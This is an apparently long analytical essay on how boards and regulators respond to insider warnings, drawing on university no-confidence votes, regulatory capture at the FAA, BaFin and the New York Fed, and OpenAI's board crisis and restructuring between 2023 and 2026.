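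Most disputes never reach a vote. In a 2021 survey by the American Association of University Professors, 7.4% of 396 respondents said their institution had held a no-confidence vote against an administrator in the previous three years, according to The Chronicle of Higher Education's *What's Behind the Surge in No-Confidence Votes?* (2022). Presidents who give way early, or whom trustees quietly replace at the first sign of trouble, do not appear in records of these votes, so the records over-represent disputes in which both sides refused to back down.

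Factors other than the strength of the complaint seem to affect whether a leader leaves after a vote of no confidence. Banner found that women were significantly more likely than men to leave office. The merits alone would explain this only if faculties had stronger grounds when they voted against women, which seems unlikely. Banner also found that changes of leadership harmed measures of university performance, which gives trustees a respectable reason to hesitate before removing a leader.

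### How trustees respond at first

None of these studies counts how often trustees publicly backed the president before or just after a vote. The Chronicle's article on a few weeks of protest in spring 2024 gives a rough idea. It describes faculty votes at eight institutions, and at four of them the trustees or the leaders of the wider university system declared their support for the president. At Indiana University, 93.1% of voting faculty had no confidence in the president, and the chair of the trustees replied that the president "will be serving as our president for years to come". Eight institutions in one unusual season are too few to support an estimate.

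Some boards respond quickly. Yeshiva University's trustees issued a statement of support on the day of the vote, as The Forward reported in *Yeshiva U. Board Backs Richard Joel Despite Faculty No-Confidence Vote*. The University of Denver said its trustees held a special meeting the same week their chancellor responded to the faculty senate, and unanimously declared their "full, unwavering, and public confidence" in him. Trustees who reply within days have probably not investigated the complaints, although they may have heard most of them before.

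Kuykendall, who has written about calls for presidents to go, told the student newspaper The Chart that a board's instinct is to support authority and that the president is "sort of like their guy". She said the president often leaves quietly within the following year, with a settlement. Reputational commitment could explain this sequence, but the board could also simply want time to find a successor.

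Sometimes the trustees are defending their own decision. Nietzel and Ambrose (2026), two former university leaders who studied about 75 votes, point out in *No-confidence votes in higher education are not just theatre* that some presidents lose votes for carrying out priorities the board had set. A president hired to cut departments will upset the people who work in them, and trustees who expected that anger will learn little from a vote confirming it. Something similar could happen at an AI company if the board approved a fast release schedule and staff then blamed the chief executive for it.

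### Two boards that changed their minds

Gallaudet University in Washington, which serves deaf students, is an unusually clear case of trustees reversing themselves. In May 2006 they chose Jane Fernandes, the provost, as the next president. The faculty voted no confidence in her within days, but the trustees stood by their choice. In October students occupied a building and blocked the campus gates, and police arrested more than 100 protesters. The faculty then voted by 138 to 24 that she should resign or the board should remove her. At the end of the month the trustees withdrew the appointment, before she took office.

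The trustees had known since May what the faculty thought, so they probably learned little about Fernandes's abilities in October. But by then the campus could not function if they kept her. The size of the protest was arguably evidence that she could not lead well, because nobody can run a university well when most of it refuses to follow them, whether or not the refusal is fair. The same people who had chosen her reversed the decision within six months, so commitment to a leader can give way when keeping that leader does enough harm.

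At Stockton University in New Jersey, the faculty held a vote of no confidence in 2015 because they felt that nobody was listening to them as the president pushed to expand into a former casino in Atlantic City. He left, which surprised trustees who had thought him a strong leader. *Crisis of Confidence* (Bourbon, 2018) does not describe any public statement of support from the trustees, so they lost a good opinion of him rather than reversing a public position. Madeleine Deininger, the incoming chair, attributed his departure partly to the board being unaware of faculty concerns.

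The trustees then gave the heads of the faculty senate and the faculty union time to speak at every meeting, and helped get a retired professor appointed to the board. This gave the trustees a regular way to hear from faculty without going through the president. If they had done this earlier, they might have heard about the problem while they could still act on it.

Stockton later opened a campus in Atlantic City anyway. At the University of Nebraska-Lincoln, faculty voted no confidence in the chancellor, Rodney Bennett, after failing to stop his plan to close academic programmes. He resigned less than two months later, but the governing board had already approved the cuts, according to Higher Ed Dive. A leader can leave after a vote while the decision that provoked it stands. Counting departures therefore exaggerates the success of staff who mainly wanted a different decision, as people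 who object to releasing an AI model usually do.

### Specific reports and general distrust

The available data cannot show whether boards respond better to a complaint they can check, such as a missing safety test, than to a declaration that staff have lost faith in a leader, though one might expect them to. Hotline studies count how often investigators agree with a report, studies of votes count how often a leader leaves, and nobody has compared the two kinds of dissent in the same organisations.

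NAVEX's figures are a partial test, because some subjects leave better evidence than others. The rates below pool reports from all the organisations in its data.

| Subject of the report | Substantiated in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Imminent threat to people, animals or property | 83% |
| Misuse of company assets | 74% |
| Data privacy | 74% |
| Product quality and safety | 69% |
| Health and safety | 64% |
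| Workplace civility | 48% |
| Accounting and auditing | 46% |
| Harassment | 45% |
| Bribery and corruption | 40% |
| Discrimination | 32% |
| Retaliation | 16% |

Investigators mostly confirm reports about physical objects and computer records at higher rates than reports that depend on a person's motives. But they confirmed reports about accounting and bribery less often than complaints about rudeness, even though accounting and bribery should leave a paper trail, perhaps partly because people who commit fraud try to hide it. The rate for accounting fell from 61% to 46% in a single year, so small differences between rows mean little. Product safety is the category closest to a warning about an AI model, and its 69% confirmation rate is encouraging, although it covers far simpler products.

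Votes of no confidence are usually much vaguer. Nietzel and Ambrose found that most came from a mixture of grievances, expressed in phrases such as "failed leadership" and "low morale". Yet about half of the presidents left within roughly a year of the vote. General distrust may therefore influence trustees even if no particular complaint persuades them, because it makes a leader harder to keep. Political support can cancel that effect. WPR's *No-Confidence Votes Unlikely To Impact UW System Leadership* reported that when five campuses in the University of Wisconsin system voted against its president, McKinniss predicted he would probably survive because the legislature and the governor supported him.

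Trustees also learn more from a vote that could have gone the other way. At Michigan State University, the faculty rejected a motion of no confidence in the president by 740 votes to 522 and passed one against the board by 1,199 to 120, according to Higher Ed Dive. Faculty who disliked everyone in authority would have passed both. McKinniss worries that votes will lose their force if they become routine, and that trustees will start "rolling their eyes".

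Researchers could use his database for a better test. They could sort the motions by whether they made a claim that trustees could check, such as a concealed deficit, and record whether the disputed decision changed as well as whether the president left. Comparing motions that narrowly passed with ones that narrowly failed would also help separate the effect of the vote from that of the trouble that led to it. But close votes may be scarce, since faculty leaders have little reason to call a vote they might lose.

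## Regulators that discounted warnings

Regulators usually lack two common reasons for a board's loyalty to executives, because they seldom choose the executives they oversee and those executives do not set regulators' pay. Yet regulators have also dismissed warnings that proved right. The usual explanation is capture, which economists have studied for longer in regulators than in boards.

### How an industry might capture its regulator

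Stigler (1971), in *The Theory of Economic Regulation*, argued that industries often want to be regulated because a government can keep out their competitors or give them money, and that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry". Small groups win contests over regulation because each member has a lot at stake, a point Stigler took from the economist Mancur Olson, according to ProMarket (2021). If a safety rule cost one aircraft maker $100 million and was worth $3 to each of 100 million passengers, it would be worth three times its cost. But the manufacturer would hire lobbyists, and no passenger would give up an afternoon for $3. Engineers who raise an alarm are on the passengers' side, and they know far more than the passengers do.

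Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that Stigler never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in his article. His phrase "as a rule" was also too strong. Sam Peltzman, who developed the theory further, offers a milder version, summarised in Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022). Drug-testing rules may well make medicines safer and still favour big companies, which can afford the tests more easily than small ones. A rule that favours the largest companies is therefore weak evidence that they control the regulator.

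Laffont and Tirole (1991) put hidden information at the centre of the theory. Suppose politicians must pay a utility enough to build a safety system. Some utilities can build it for $60 million and others need $100 million, but politicians cannot tell which. To be sure of getting the system they pay $100 million, and a low-cost utility keeps the extra $40 million, which economists call an information rent. An inspector who finds proof of the low cost can hide it but cannot forge it, so the utility would spend up to $40 million to keep the inspector silent. Favours such as a future job are worth less to the inspector than they cost the utility. If each dollar spent on them is worth 50 cents to the inspector, politicians must offer a reward of $20 million for the proof or find a way to shrink the rent.

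Laffont and Tirole concluded that an industry has most power over its regulator when it wants information kept hidden. Their model also suggests why it matters who receives a warning. An inspector's silence is worth only half as much to a utility if an employee has an even chance of telling the politicians directly. But if the employee can tell only the inspector, the inspector can hide that warning too.

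A regulator can also come to favour a company without any such bargain. It may use the company's own data, recruit from the industry and lose staff to it, and gradually adopt the industry's view of which risks are normal.

### What studies of each channel have found

Dal Bó (2006) reviewed the research on regulatory capture and found far more theory than evidence. Some of the better evidence on concentrated interests comes from Besley and Coate (2003), who found that household electricity prices were lower in American states where voters elect utility regulators than in states where politicians appoint them. That fits Stigler's theory, although voters may just value low prices more than reliable supply.

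Research on whether the "revolving door" between regulators and industry makes regulators lenient is mixed. Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018) found that American patent examiners granted more patents to firms that later hired them, and that those patents seemed to be of lower quality. But deHaan and co-authors (2015), who followed 336 lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission, mostly found that those who went on to private law firms had been tougher in enforcement. Lawyers can also impress future employers by being good at catching fraud. In American banking, state and federal examiners take turns inspecting the same banks. Agarwal and co-authors (2014) found that federal examiners lowered ratings almost twice as often as state examiners did. They found no sign that future jobs explained the state examiners' leniency, and concern for the local economy explained it better.

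The evidence is strongest for regulators' dependence on data that companies pay for. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) ran an experiment that instead assigned some auditors to factories at random, paid them from a central fund and occasionally rechecked their measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories then polluted less. The experiment changed several things at once, so it cannot show which mattered most.

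A shared outlook is the hardest channel to measure. Veltrop and de Haan (2014) surveyed financial supervisors in the Netherlands and found that those who identified with the industry did their supervisory work less well. This is suggestive, but a survey cannot easily show whether the identification or the weaker work came first. Carpenter and Moss, who edited *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), complain that people often allege capture on thin evidence. They want proof that the industry pushed for a policy, that the policy shifted in the industry's favor, and that the public was harmed as a result, a standard that few official inquiries meet.

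### Boeing and the Federal Aviation Administration

Two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. In each, software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because a single faulty sensor gave a false reading of the aircraft's angle. The fullest official account is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020).

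The warnings about MCAS came from inside Boeing. In 2015 one engineer asked whether the system was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. In 2016 another questioned whether pilots could cope if it activated repeatedly. Boeing's reviewers found "No real requirement violation" in response to that concern and made small adjustments. In a simulator in 2012, a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to MCAS and had called the result "catastrophic". Federal guidelines assume that pilots react within four seconds. Several people who knew of these problems were authorised representatives, Boeing employees who check designs on behalf of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). None of them told the FAA, and no rule specifically required them to.

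The FAA certified the aircraft in March 2017. Under an older system, engineers who did certification work had dealt regularly with a contact at the agency. Under the new one, Boeing appointed about 1,500 representatives, who communicated with the FAA's experts through Boeing managers, partly to reduce the number of questions the experts had to answer. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the representatives who replied said they had felt undue pressure. Within the FAA, test pilots knew that Boeing had made MCAS more powerful in 2016, but the officials who let Boeing delete MCAS from the pilots' manual did not.

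In other disputes the FAA's own engineers gave the warning and their managers overruled them.

- **The 737 MAX's rudder cable.** Engineers thought that fragments from an exploding engine could cut it. At least six refused to approve Boeing's proposed way of complying with the rules, and an expert panel and a review board both agreed with them. In all, 13 technical experts, four managers and a pilot objected. The responsible manager replied that the agency had followed its rules and procedures, and the design stood.
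- **Lightning protection on the 787.** Boeing stopped putting copper foil on part of the wing and built about 40 sets of wings before the FAA had approved the change. The FAA's Boeing office rejected it on 22 February 2019 because of the risk of igniting fuel. Boeing appealed, and FAA managers reversed the decision a week later.
- **Lithium batteries on the 787.** According to a former FAA engineer, a colleague proposed a steel case to contain fires, but managers left the decision to Boeing's representatives, who did without one. After two battery incidents in January 2013, the FAA grounded the aircraft and then required a steel case.

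The House Committee blamed regulatory capture for the FAA's part in the crashes. Its evidence of capture is stronger for the rudder cable than for MCAS. The FAA could not discount warnings about MCAS that it never received, so information asymmetry explains more of that failure, although the agency had agreed to the system that made it so dependent on Boeing. With the rudder cable, FAA managers had their engineers' full analysis and still sided with the company, as one would expect of a captured regulator.

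Building before approval can also put pressure on a regulator, as in the copper foil case. Once Boeing had built the wings, a refusal would have cost it millions of dollars, and one FAA official thought the company had created this pressure deliberately. Ali Bahrami, then the agency's head of aviation safety, replied that manufacturers may build what they like at their own risk, as long as they don't deliver it without approval. Boeing may simply have expected to win approval on the merits. An AI company that announces a launch date before it finishes testing puts its overseers in a similar position.

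Boeing and the FAA both maintained that the certification had followed the rules, and managers are entitled to overrule their staff. A committee appointed by the transport secretary concluded in January 2020 that the delegation system was effective. Democratic staff wrote the House report, but a Republican-led Senate committee also criticized the FAA harshly in December 2020, so partisanship is unlikely to explain much of the criticism. The House report's survey evidence is weaker. In an internal survey of FAA safety staff, 49% of respondents doubted that anyone would address safety concerns, but only a quarter of staff responded, so the true share could be from about 12% to 87%. Of those who responded, 69% said they were comfortable reporting problems.

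Embedded assessors are the closest parallel at AI companies. Outside organisations employ OpenAI's assessors, which removes one weakness of Boeing's arrangement. The Boeing case suggests also asking whether an assessor can report a concern to an outside authority without first persuading someone at the company.

### BaFin and Wirecard

In June 2020 Wirecard, a payments company in Germany's main share index, admitted that €1.9 billion of its reported cash probably did not exist. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) then reviewed how German regulators had supervised Wirecard's accounts. Its *Fast Track Peer Review* (2020) lists warnings going back five years. The Financial Times questioned the accounts in 2015. Early in 2016 a little-known research firm, Zatarra, accused Wirecard of fraud and money laundering. That September a whistleblower wrote to the Financial Reporting Enforcement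 Panel (FREP), a private body that checked companies' accounts before BaFin, the state regulator, became involved. In January 2019 the Financial Times used documents from another whistleblower to report forged contracts in Singapore.

FREP was already examining Wirecard's 2014 accounts when the first whistleblower wrote, and it closed the case three months later without finding an error. BaFin concentrated on the critics. In 2016 it investigated whether short sellers, who sell borrowed shares to profit if the price falls, had manipulated Wirecard's share price. Two days after the Singapore story, it opened another manipulation inquiry. On 15 February 2019 it asked FREP to examine Wirecard's accounts, and three days later it banned short sales of Wirecard shares for two months. In April it filed a criminal complaint against several traders and two journalists.

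Until the end of October 2019, FREP's examination did not cover the partner companies that supposedly produced most of Wirecard's profit. FREP then decided to wait for a special audit by KPMG, an accounting firm that Wirecard had hired. KPMG reported in April 2020 that Wirecard could not produce bank statements for an account said to hold €1 billion. BaFin could legally take over the examination if it had "substantial doubts" about FREP's work, but it still concluded twice in May that it had none.

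ESMA found too little scepticism, and confusion between FREP and BaFin over whose job it was to deal with fraud. BaFin's accounting team had missed relevant articles, even ones that made the share price fall sharply. ESMA did not blame a shortage of people or skill. FREP's examiners had 26 years of experience on average, and FREP had never spent its whole budget for special investigations.

ESMA also had doubts about BaFin's independence. BaFin sent the finance ministry at least 17 reports about Wirecard, some before it acted. ESMA found no concrete evidence that the ministry had influenced BaFin, but it had no full record of telephone calls between the two. Some of BaFin's market-abuse staff had traded Wirecard shares, and BaFin did not know which shares its employees owned. These facts show only that capture was possible.

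A simpler explanation is that BaFin decided whether to believe the critics based on its suspicion of their motives. Short sellers can profit from false rumours, so investigating them was reasonable, but they also profit from true reports. When a critic stands to gain, a regulator should check the claim more carefully. An AI company can raise the same doubt about a researcher who has left for a competitor, and a regulator should respond in the same way.

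ESMA excluded market abuse and short selling from its review, so it did not assess BaFin's most controversial actions. ESMA had given a favourable opinion on the short-selling ban. Giegold (2020), in *ESMA report on Wirecard reveals deficits at BaFin*, criticised the narrow framework of such reviews. BETTER FINANCE (2020), a federation of investors, complained that BaFin's only apparent reaction to the Financial Times's reporting was to pursue the newspaper, but ESMA's timeline shows that BaFin had also asked for the accounts to be examined. Prosecutors dropped the case against the journalists in September 2020.

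### The New York Fed's report on itself

The Federal Reserve Bank of New York supervises some of the largest American banks. In the late spring of 2009 its president, William Dudley, asked David Beim, a finance professor and former banker, to study what its supervisors should learn from the financial crisis, as Beim (2014) told the Senate. The supervisors Beim's team interviewed warned of colleagues who deferred too much to the banks, were slow to press their findings, and worked in a culture where people feared to speak up. One said that capture had set in within three weeks on the job.

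Beim's team had a free hand partly because the report was meant to stay internal, according to Common Dreams (2014). Confidentiality probably made the staff more candid, but it also meant that nobody outside could press the New York Fed to act on what the staff said. The report became public only after the official inquiry into the financial crisis obtained it.

The New York Fed reorganised its supervision and hired new specialists. One of them, Carmen Segarra, concluded that Goldman Sachs had no adequate policy on conflicts of interest. She said her superiors pressed her to change that finding, and she secretly recorded many of her meetings. The New York Fed dismissed her in May 2012, after seven months, but denied that her finding was the reason. A court rejected her lawsuit on legal grounds without settling what had happened.

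Beim blamed a shared outlook and a habit of seeking consensus more than jobs or favours. An examiner who works inside a bank also depends on its staff for documents and explanations, and so has good reason to avoid quarrels with them. Seeking consensus weakens findings, because each person who has to agree can remove whatever they consider too strong.

His report was a draft based on interviews, so it does not show how often deference changed a decision. The staff were also looking back after a disaster, when it is easy to remember having had doubts. How much changed afterwards is disputed. Hockett (2014), a law professor, told the Senate of possible shortcomings in carrying out the recommendations made after the crisis. Two years later the Federal Reserve OIG (2016), the system's internal watchdog, examined why supervision staff at the regional Reserve Banks held back their views. The reasons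 it found included fear of retaliation, a belief that nothing would happen, and an expectation that people should be completely sure before they spoke. Requiring certainty would prevent most useful warnings about AI, which are usually about probabilities. The watchdog also found managers who were good at drawing out their staff's opinions.

### When a regulator's reputation helps

Daniel Carpenter's *Reputation and Power* (2010), a history of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), is the best-known argument that regulators can resist industry to protect their own reputations. In 1960 and 1961, FDA reviewer Frances Kelsey repeatedly refused to approve the sedative thalidomide because the evidence of its safety was poor. The manufacturer complained to her superiors, who backed her. The drug turned out to have caused thousands of birth defects abroad, and the FDA became known as the agency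 that had kept it off the American market.

Carpenter argues that this reputation gave the FDA power over companies and a strong motive to protect its reputation. If the agency approves a dangerous drug, the victims are visible, but few people know that a drug it delayed would have helped them. Such a regulator may well be too cautious, but it has good reason to listen to a reviewer who doubts a drug.

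The same motive can lead a regulator to discount warnings about a product it has already approved. David Graham, an FDA safety officer, told the Senate in 2004 that his managers had pressed him to soften his findings about the heart risks of Vioxx, a painkiller the agency had approved five years earlier. The FDA disputed his account. After the first 737 MAX crash, the FAA estimated that the fleet might suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if nobody fixed the fault. The agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software, and grounded it only after the second crash, when China, the European Union and Canada had already done so. Reluctance to admit a mistake could explain the delay, but so could the high cost of grounding and a belief that the fix would arrive in time.

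A regulator's concern for its reputation should therefore help dissenting staff most before it approves a product. The attorneys general who hold OpenAI to its promises do not certify its models, so they have less reputation at stake if they miss a dangerous model than the FDA has if it approves a dangerous drug.

Regulators sometimes act quickly on an insider's warning. In September 2015 Erika Cheung, a former laboratory worker at the blood-testing company Theranos, wrote to the federal agency that oversees medical laboratories. John Carreyrou's *Bad Blood* (2018) reports that inspectors arrived within days. They found problems that put patients in immediate danger, and in 2016 the agency revoked the laboratory's certificate and barred the founder, Elizabeth Holmes, from running a laboratory for two years.

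Cheung described faults, such as failed quality tests, that the agency could check by entering the laboratory instead of relying on the company's account. But Carreyrou's Wall Street Journal articles began during the inspection, so Cheung's letter alone may not have been enough to bring about the penalties.

### Hindsight and the missing cases

People who know an outcome tend to overestimate how easy it was to foresee. Kamin and Rachlinski (1995) asked some participants whether a city should pay for a flood precaution, and 24% said yes. They told others that the city had declined and a flood had followed, and 57% of them called the decision negligent. Warning participants against hindsight made no real difference.

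ESMA's reviewers knew of the danger and challenged one another about it, but the experiment gives some reason to doubt that this was enough. A better safeguard is to judge decisions before their outcome is known, or decisions where the feared harm never happened. The disputes over the rudder cable and the copper foil come close to the second kind, because neither part caused the MAX crashes. The objection to the FAA's handling of them is that managers overruled a large body of expert opinion without a convincing answer, and this would hold even if no such aircraft ever had an accident. But investigators went looking for these disputes because of the crashes, so the disputes are not a fair sample either.

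Like other published cases, these three failures cannot show how often overseers wrongly dismiss warnings. The House Committee described three occasions on which FAA managers did not follow their engineers' advice. Those could be half of the engineers' objections or 1% of them. The FAA could calculate the share, because its engineers record formal objections in writing.

### Checking the procedure instead of the claim

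Officials in the Boeing and Wirecard cases repeatedly responded to warnings about safety or fraud with statements about procedure, which could be accurate even if the warnings were right. When engineers said that an engine fragment could cut the rudder cable, a manager replied that the agency had followed its rules. When a Boeing engineer asked whether pilots could control the aircraft, colleagues found no violation of a requirement. After journalists reported that much of Wirecard's business was fictitious, BaFin decided that it had no substantial doubts about how another body was conducting its examination.

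The New York Fed fits this pattern less well, since its supervisors' doubts often faded before anyone had to answer them. The inspectors at Theranos, by contrast, went to check whether the tests worked. One success doesn't prove that checking made the difference, and regulators probably send procedural replies to plenty of mistaken warnings too. But officials have a reason to prefer such replies. If the warning later proves right, they can still show that they followed the process, much as a board can under the business judgment rule.

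## OpenAI from 2023 to 2026

In November 2023 OpenAI's board did roughly the opposite of what the FAA and BaFin had done. It believed the insiders and removed the chief executive without asking for his side, then agreed within five days to take him back.

### A board that sided with the dissenters

The board had six members. Sam Altman, Greg Brockman (the chair) and Ilya Sutskever (the chief scientist) worked for the company. The outsiders were Adam D'Angelo, who runs the website Quora; Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University; and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur who had joined in November 2018, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026).

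Much of the public evidence about their reasons comes from *Musk v. Altman*, in which Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, challenged its turn towards profit. Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) reports his testimony that he had spent about a year gathering evidence for the board that Altman showed a "consistent pattern of lying". In the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, from before the trial, he said he had been waiting until most directors were not obviously friendly with Altman. Three directors left during 2023, reducing the board from nine members to six, so four votes were enough to remove Altman. Sutskever then sent a 52-page memo by disappearing email to only the three outside directors, because he thought Altman would find a way to bury the matter if he heard about it.

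Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, had similar complaints. In recorded testimony quoted in Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026), she said that Altman would tell one person one thing and another the opposite, and that he had at times deceived her. The outside directors had their own grievances. Toner said on a 2024 podcast that the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter, and that Altman had not told directors he owned OpenAI's start-up investment fund.

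On 17 November 2023, the three outside directors and Sutskever voted to remove Altman. They said publicly that he had not been "consistently candid" with the board, but gave no examples.

Sutskever's wait is some of the clearest evidence for capture in these cases, because an insider with a serious complaint held it back until the board's membership changed. When the directors joined also fits the research on co-option. Of the five directors other than Altman, only Toner had joined after he became chief executive in 2019. Coles and colleagues would expect such a board to be fairly ready to dismiss Altman.

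The episode fits the information explanation too. Directors who normally heard about the company from Altman began to hear about it from his senior colleagues, and they acted. But they now depended on two other executives instead, and a board in this position can wrongly side with dissenters as easily as with the executive. Sutskever said in his deposition that most of the screenshots in his memo came from Murati. He had not checked some of the claims with the people they concerned, and he had come to think that second-hand knowledge should be investigated further.

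Altman denied the main charge. "I was not trying to deceive the board," he testified, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*, and he blamed "misunderstandings". The witnesses against him spoke under oath, but more than two years after the events and in a case brought by the owner of a competitor. Their testimony is fairly good evidence that senior staff distrusted Altman in 2023, but weaker evidence of whether they were right to.

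### Why 747 signatures prevailed

The board named Murati interim chief executive and replaced her two days later with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video site Twitch. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, then offered Altman and Brockman jobs running a new research group. OpenAI's employees wrote to the board demanding that the directors resign and Altman return. They said they might otherwise follow him to Microsoft, which had promised jobs for them all. Eventually 747 of about 770 employees signed the letter. On the night of 21 November the board agreed to take Altman back. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. D'Angelo stayed, and Bret Taylor, a technology executive, and Larry Summers, a former US treasury secretary, joined him.

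OpenAI's board first sided with the dissenters, then gave way to the largest staff petition in the company's history, which supported the executive. These events contradict both parts of the simple account in which overseers side with executives and ignore their staff.

The signatures were weak evidence about whether Altman had been honest with directors, which was the board's complaint. Few of the 770 employees who signed had seen him deal with the board. They reasonably complained that the directors had never given them written evidence for the allegations. Here the overseers knew things that the staff did not, the reverse of the usual gap in information. The signatures were also far from independent, since colleagues were urging each other to sign over a frantic weekend. Many employees also had money at stake. OpenAI had been arranging for them to sell shares at a price that valued the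 company at about $86 billion, and the sale was unlikely to go ahead if Altman left.

The letter was hard to ignore, though, as a forecast of what the staff would do next. Suppose the directors valued OpenAI at 100 under Altman and 120 under a better leader, but at only 5 if nearly everyone left. Keeping him out would have been worthwhile only if the chance of a walkout was below about 17%, so the threat did not need to be very believable. Business Insider later reported that many employees had little wish to work for Microsoft, and one called the letter a bluff. But each signature made the threat more credible, because anyone who stayed behind would have owned shares in an almost empty company.

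A director could have disputed the 5. The New York Times reported that Toner told OpenAI's executives that the company's destruction could be consistent with its mission, which was to make sure AI benefits humanity. If the alternative to Altman had been no OpenAI, that argument might have been enough for the board to hold its position through the weekend. Microsoft's offer badly weakened the argument, because the same people would have done much the same work for a company that no charity controlled.

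Reputational commitment explains little here. Directors who had publicly dismissed a chief executive should have been reluctant to admit a mistake, but Sutskever reversed himself in three days. He and Murati signed the employees' letter, and he posted that he deeply regretted his part in the board's actions and would do everything he could to reunite the company. He had not necessarily changed his mind about Altman, since he repeated his complaints at the trial. Murati had also stayed in touch with Altman while she was replacing him. When he asked her by text whether things were going well or badly, she answered "Sam this is very bad", according to Fortune (2026). Dissenters who expect to keep working with or under a leader have good reason to stay in touch.

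### The WilmerHale review

As part of the settlement, Altman agreed to stay off the board for the time being and to accept an outside investigation of what had happened. Taylor and Summers oversaw the investigation and hired the law firm WilmerHale to conduct it. Its lawyers interviewed former directors, executives and other witnesses, and reviewed more than 30,000 documents.

On 8 March 2024 OpenAI released a summary of WilmerHale's findings, a few paragraphs long, but did not publish a report. According to the summary, WilmerHale found that trust between Altman and the previous board had broken down. It concluded that the directors had acted within their broad discretion in dismissing him, but that his conduct "did not mandate removal". They had acted in haste, without a full inquiry or giving him a chance to respond, and had not expected the dismissal to destabilise the company. The summary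 also stated that the decision had not been driven by concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. The board expressed full confidence in Altman, reinstated him as a director and appointed three others. It also set up a whistleblower hotline and tightened its conflict-of-interest policy.

WilmerHale found that Altman's conduct did not mandate removal, but also that the board had been entitled to dismiss him. Both findings can hold because a board may dismiss a chief executive for many reasons that do not oblige it to. The summary did not state whether Altman had misled the directors or whether the senior staff's complaints were accurate. Toner and McCauley said the same day that they had told the investigators that deception, manipulation and resistance to thorough oversight should be unacceptable.

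They went further in The Economist that May, writing that several senior leaders had privately told the board that Altman cultivated "a toxic culture of lying", and concluding that AI companies cannot be trusted to govern themselves. Taylor and Summers replied in the same magazine a few days later. They rejected the two women's account and cited the WilmerHale review to dispute that safety concerns had made it necessary to replace Altman. They added that they had found him highly forthcoming in six months of almost daily contact.

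Taylor and Summers gave reasons for their refusal, but readers could not check most of them. The two had seen the results of a much fuller inquiry than the previous board made, which gave them a considerable advantage over their critics. Their own experience of Altman was weaker evidence. He had just lost his job over a lack of candour, so he had good reason to be candid with the new directors for six months, and he would have seemed just as forthcoming if he had withheld something from them.

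Commitment may also have mattered. Taylor and Summers had not originally chosen Altman, but they took their seats in the deal that brought him back. Concluding that the dismissal was right would have undone that deal and possibly set off the walkout again. By March 2024, five of the six directors other than Altman had joined while he was chief executive. They were not all his choices, since the old board had negotiated over the first two, but Sutskever would have found it harder to assemble four votes against Altman on this board.

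The senior dissenters soon left. Sutskever and Jan Leike, who together led the team working on how to control very powerful AI, resigned in May 2024, and Leike said publicly that OpenAI had put products ahead of safety. OpenAI disbanded the team. The Irish Times (2024) reported that within weeks the company created the Safety and Security Committee and gave it 90 days to evaluate the company's safeguards. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had also resigned, told Fortune (2024) that his worries predated the struggle over Altman, but that the removal of three safety-minded directors had been a turning point. He described a "chilling effect" on staff who wanted to publish research about the risks of highly capable AI. OpenAI did not respond to Fortune. Kokotajlo could not speak for everyone who had left, but employees who shared his view now had less reason to take concerns to the board.

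### The former employees and the attorneys general

In December 2024 OpenAI announced a plan to turn its commercial company into a public benefit corporation. The charity would own shares in the company but no longer control it. OpenAI argued that investors would not supply the enormous sums it needed while the charity was in control and investors' profits were capped. Rosie Campbell, a former employee, disputed part of this argument at the 2026 trial. According to The Mendocino Voice, she accepted under cross-examination that OpenAI needed a great deal of computing power for commercial products, but said it was "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission".

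Former employees had little reason to take their objections to OpenAI's board, which had approved the plan. In April 2025 ten of them, including Page Hedley, a former policy and ethics adviser, wrote instead to the attorneys general of California and Delaware. Three Nobel laureates also signed, along with law professors and AI researchers, and the letter started the Not For Private Gain campaign. OpenAI's charity is incorporated in Delaware and operates mostly in California. In both states, the attorney general can sue to stop a charity from giving up assets it holds for the public.

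The signatories asked the attorneys general to stop the restructuring and keep the charity in control. They also asked them to demand answers about how the plan would serve the charity's purpose, and to make sure its board was independent enough to protect that purpose. They pointed out that the public stood to lose a structure in which directors owed their duty to the mission, not to shareholders, and any profit above the cap on investors' returns belonged to the charity.

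Less than two weeks later, on 5 May, OpenAI announced that the charity would stay in control after all. It said it had decided this after hearing from civic leaders and talking to the two attorneys general. The signatories wrote again a week later, saying the revised plan was still inadequate because formal control might mean little in practice.

The attorneys general finished their reviews on 28 October 2025. Delaware issued a statement that it had no objection, and California signed a memorandum of understanding with the company. Both let the restructuring go ahead on conditions. These secured the charity's power, as the OpenAI Foundation, to choose and remove the company's directors, and the Safety and Security Committee's power to halt a release. They also included the following:

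- On questions of safety and security, the company's directors must consider only the mission and not the financial interests of shareholders.
- Within a year, at least two of the Foundation's directors, including the committee's chair, must not sit on the company's board.
- OpenAI must tell the attorneys general in advance about significant changes to its governance.

The former employees therefore won most of what they wanted on formal control, but they lost the cap on investors' profits. In exchange for the cap, the Foundation received a stake of about 26%, worth some $130 billion at the time, and a right to more shares if their price rose more than tenfold over 15 years. The former employees got fairly little on board independence, since the same people could fill nearly all the seats on both boards. Christiano's appointment in September 2026 appears to have given OpenAI its second director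 who sits on only one of the boards, about a month before the deadline.

It is unclear whether the letter changed this outcome or merely supported officials who had already made up their minds. Delaware's attorney general had begun asking about the plan in 2024, before OpenAI announced it. Musk was suing to stop the conversion, a coalition of Californian charities was campaigning against it, and Meta had urged California to block it. The former employees could add an insider's account of what OpenAI had promised recruits about its structure.

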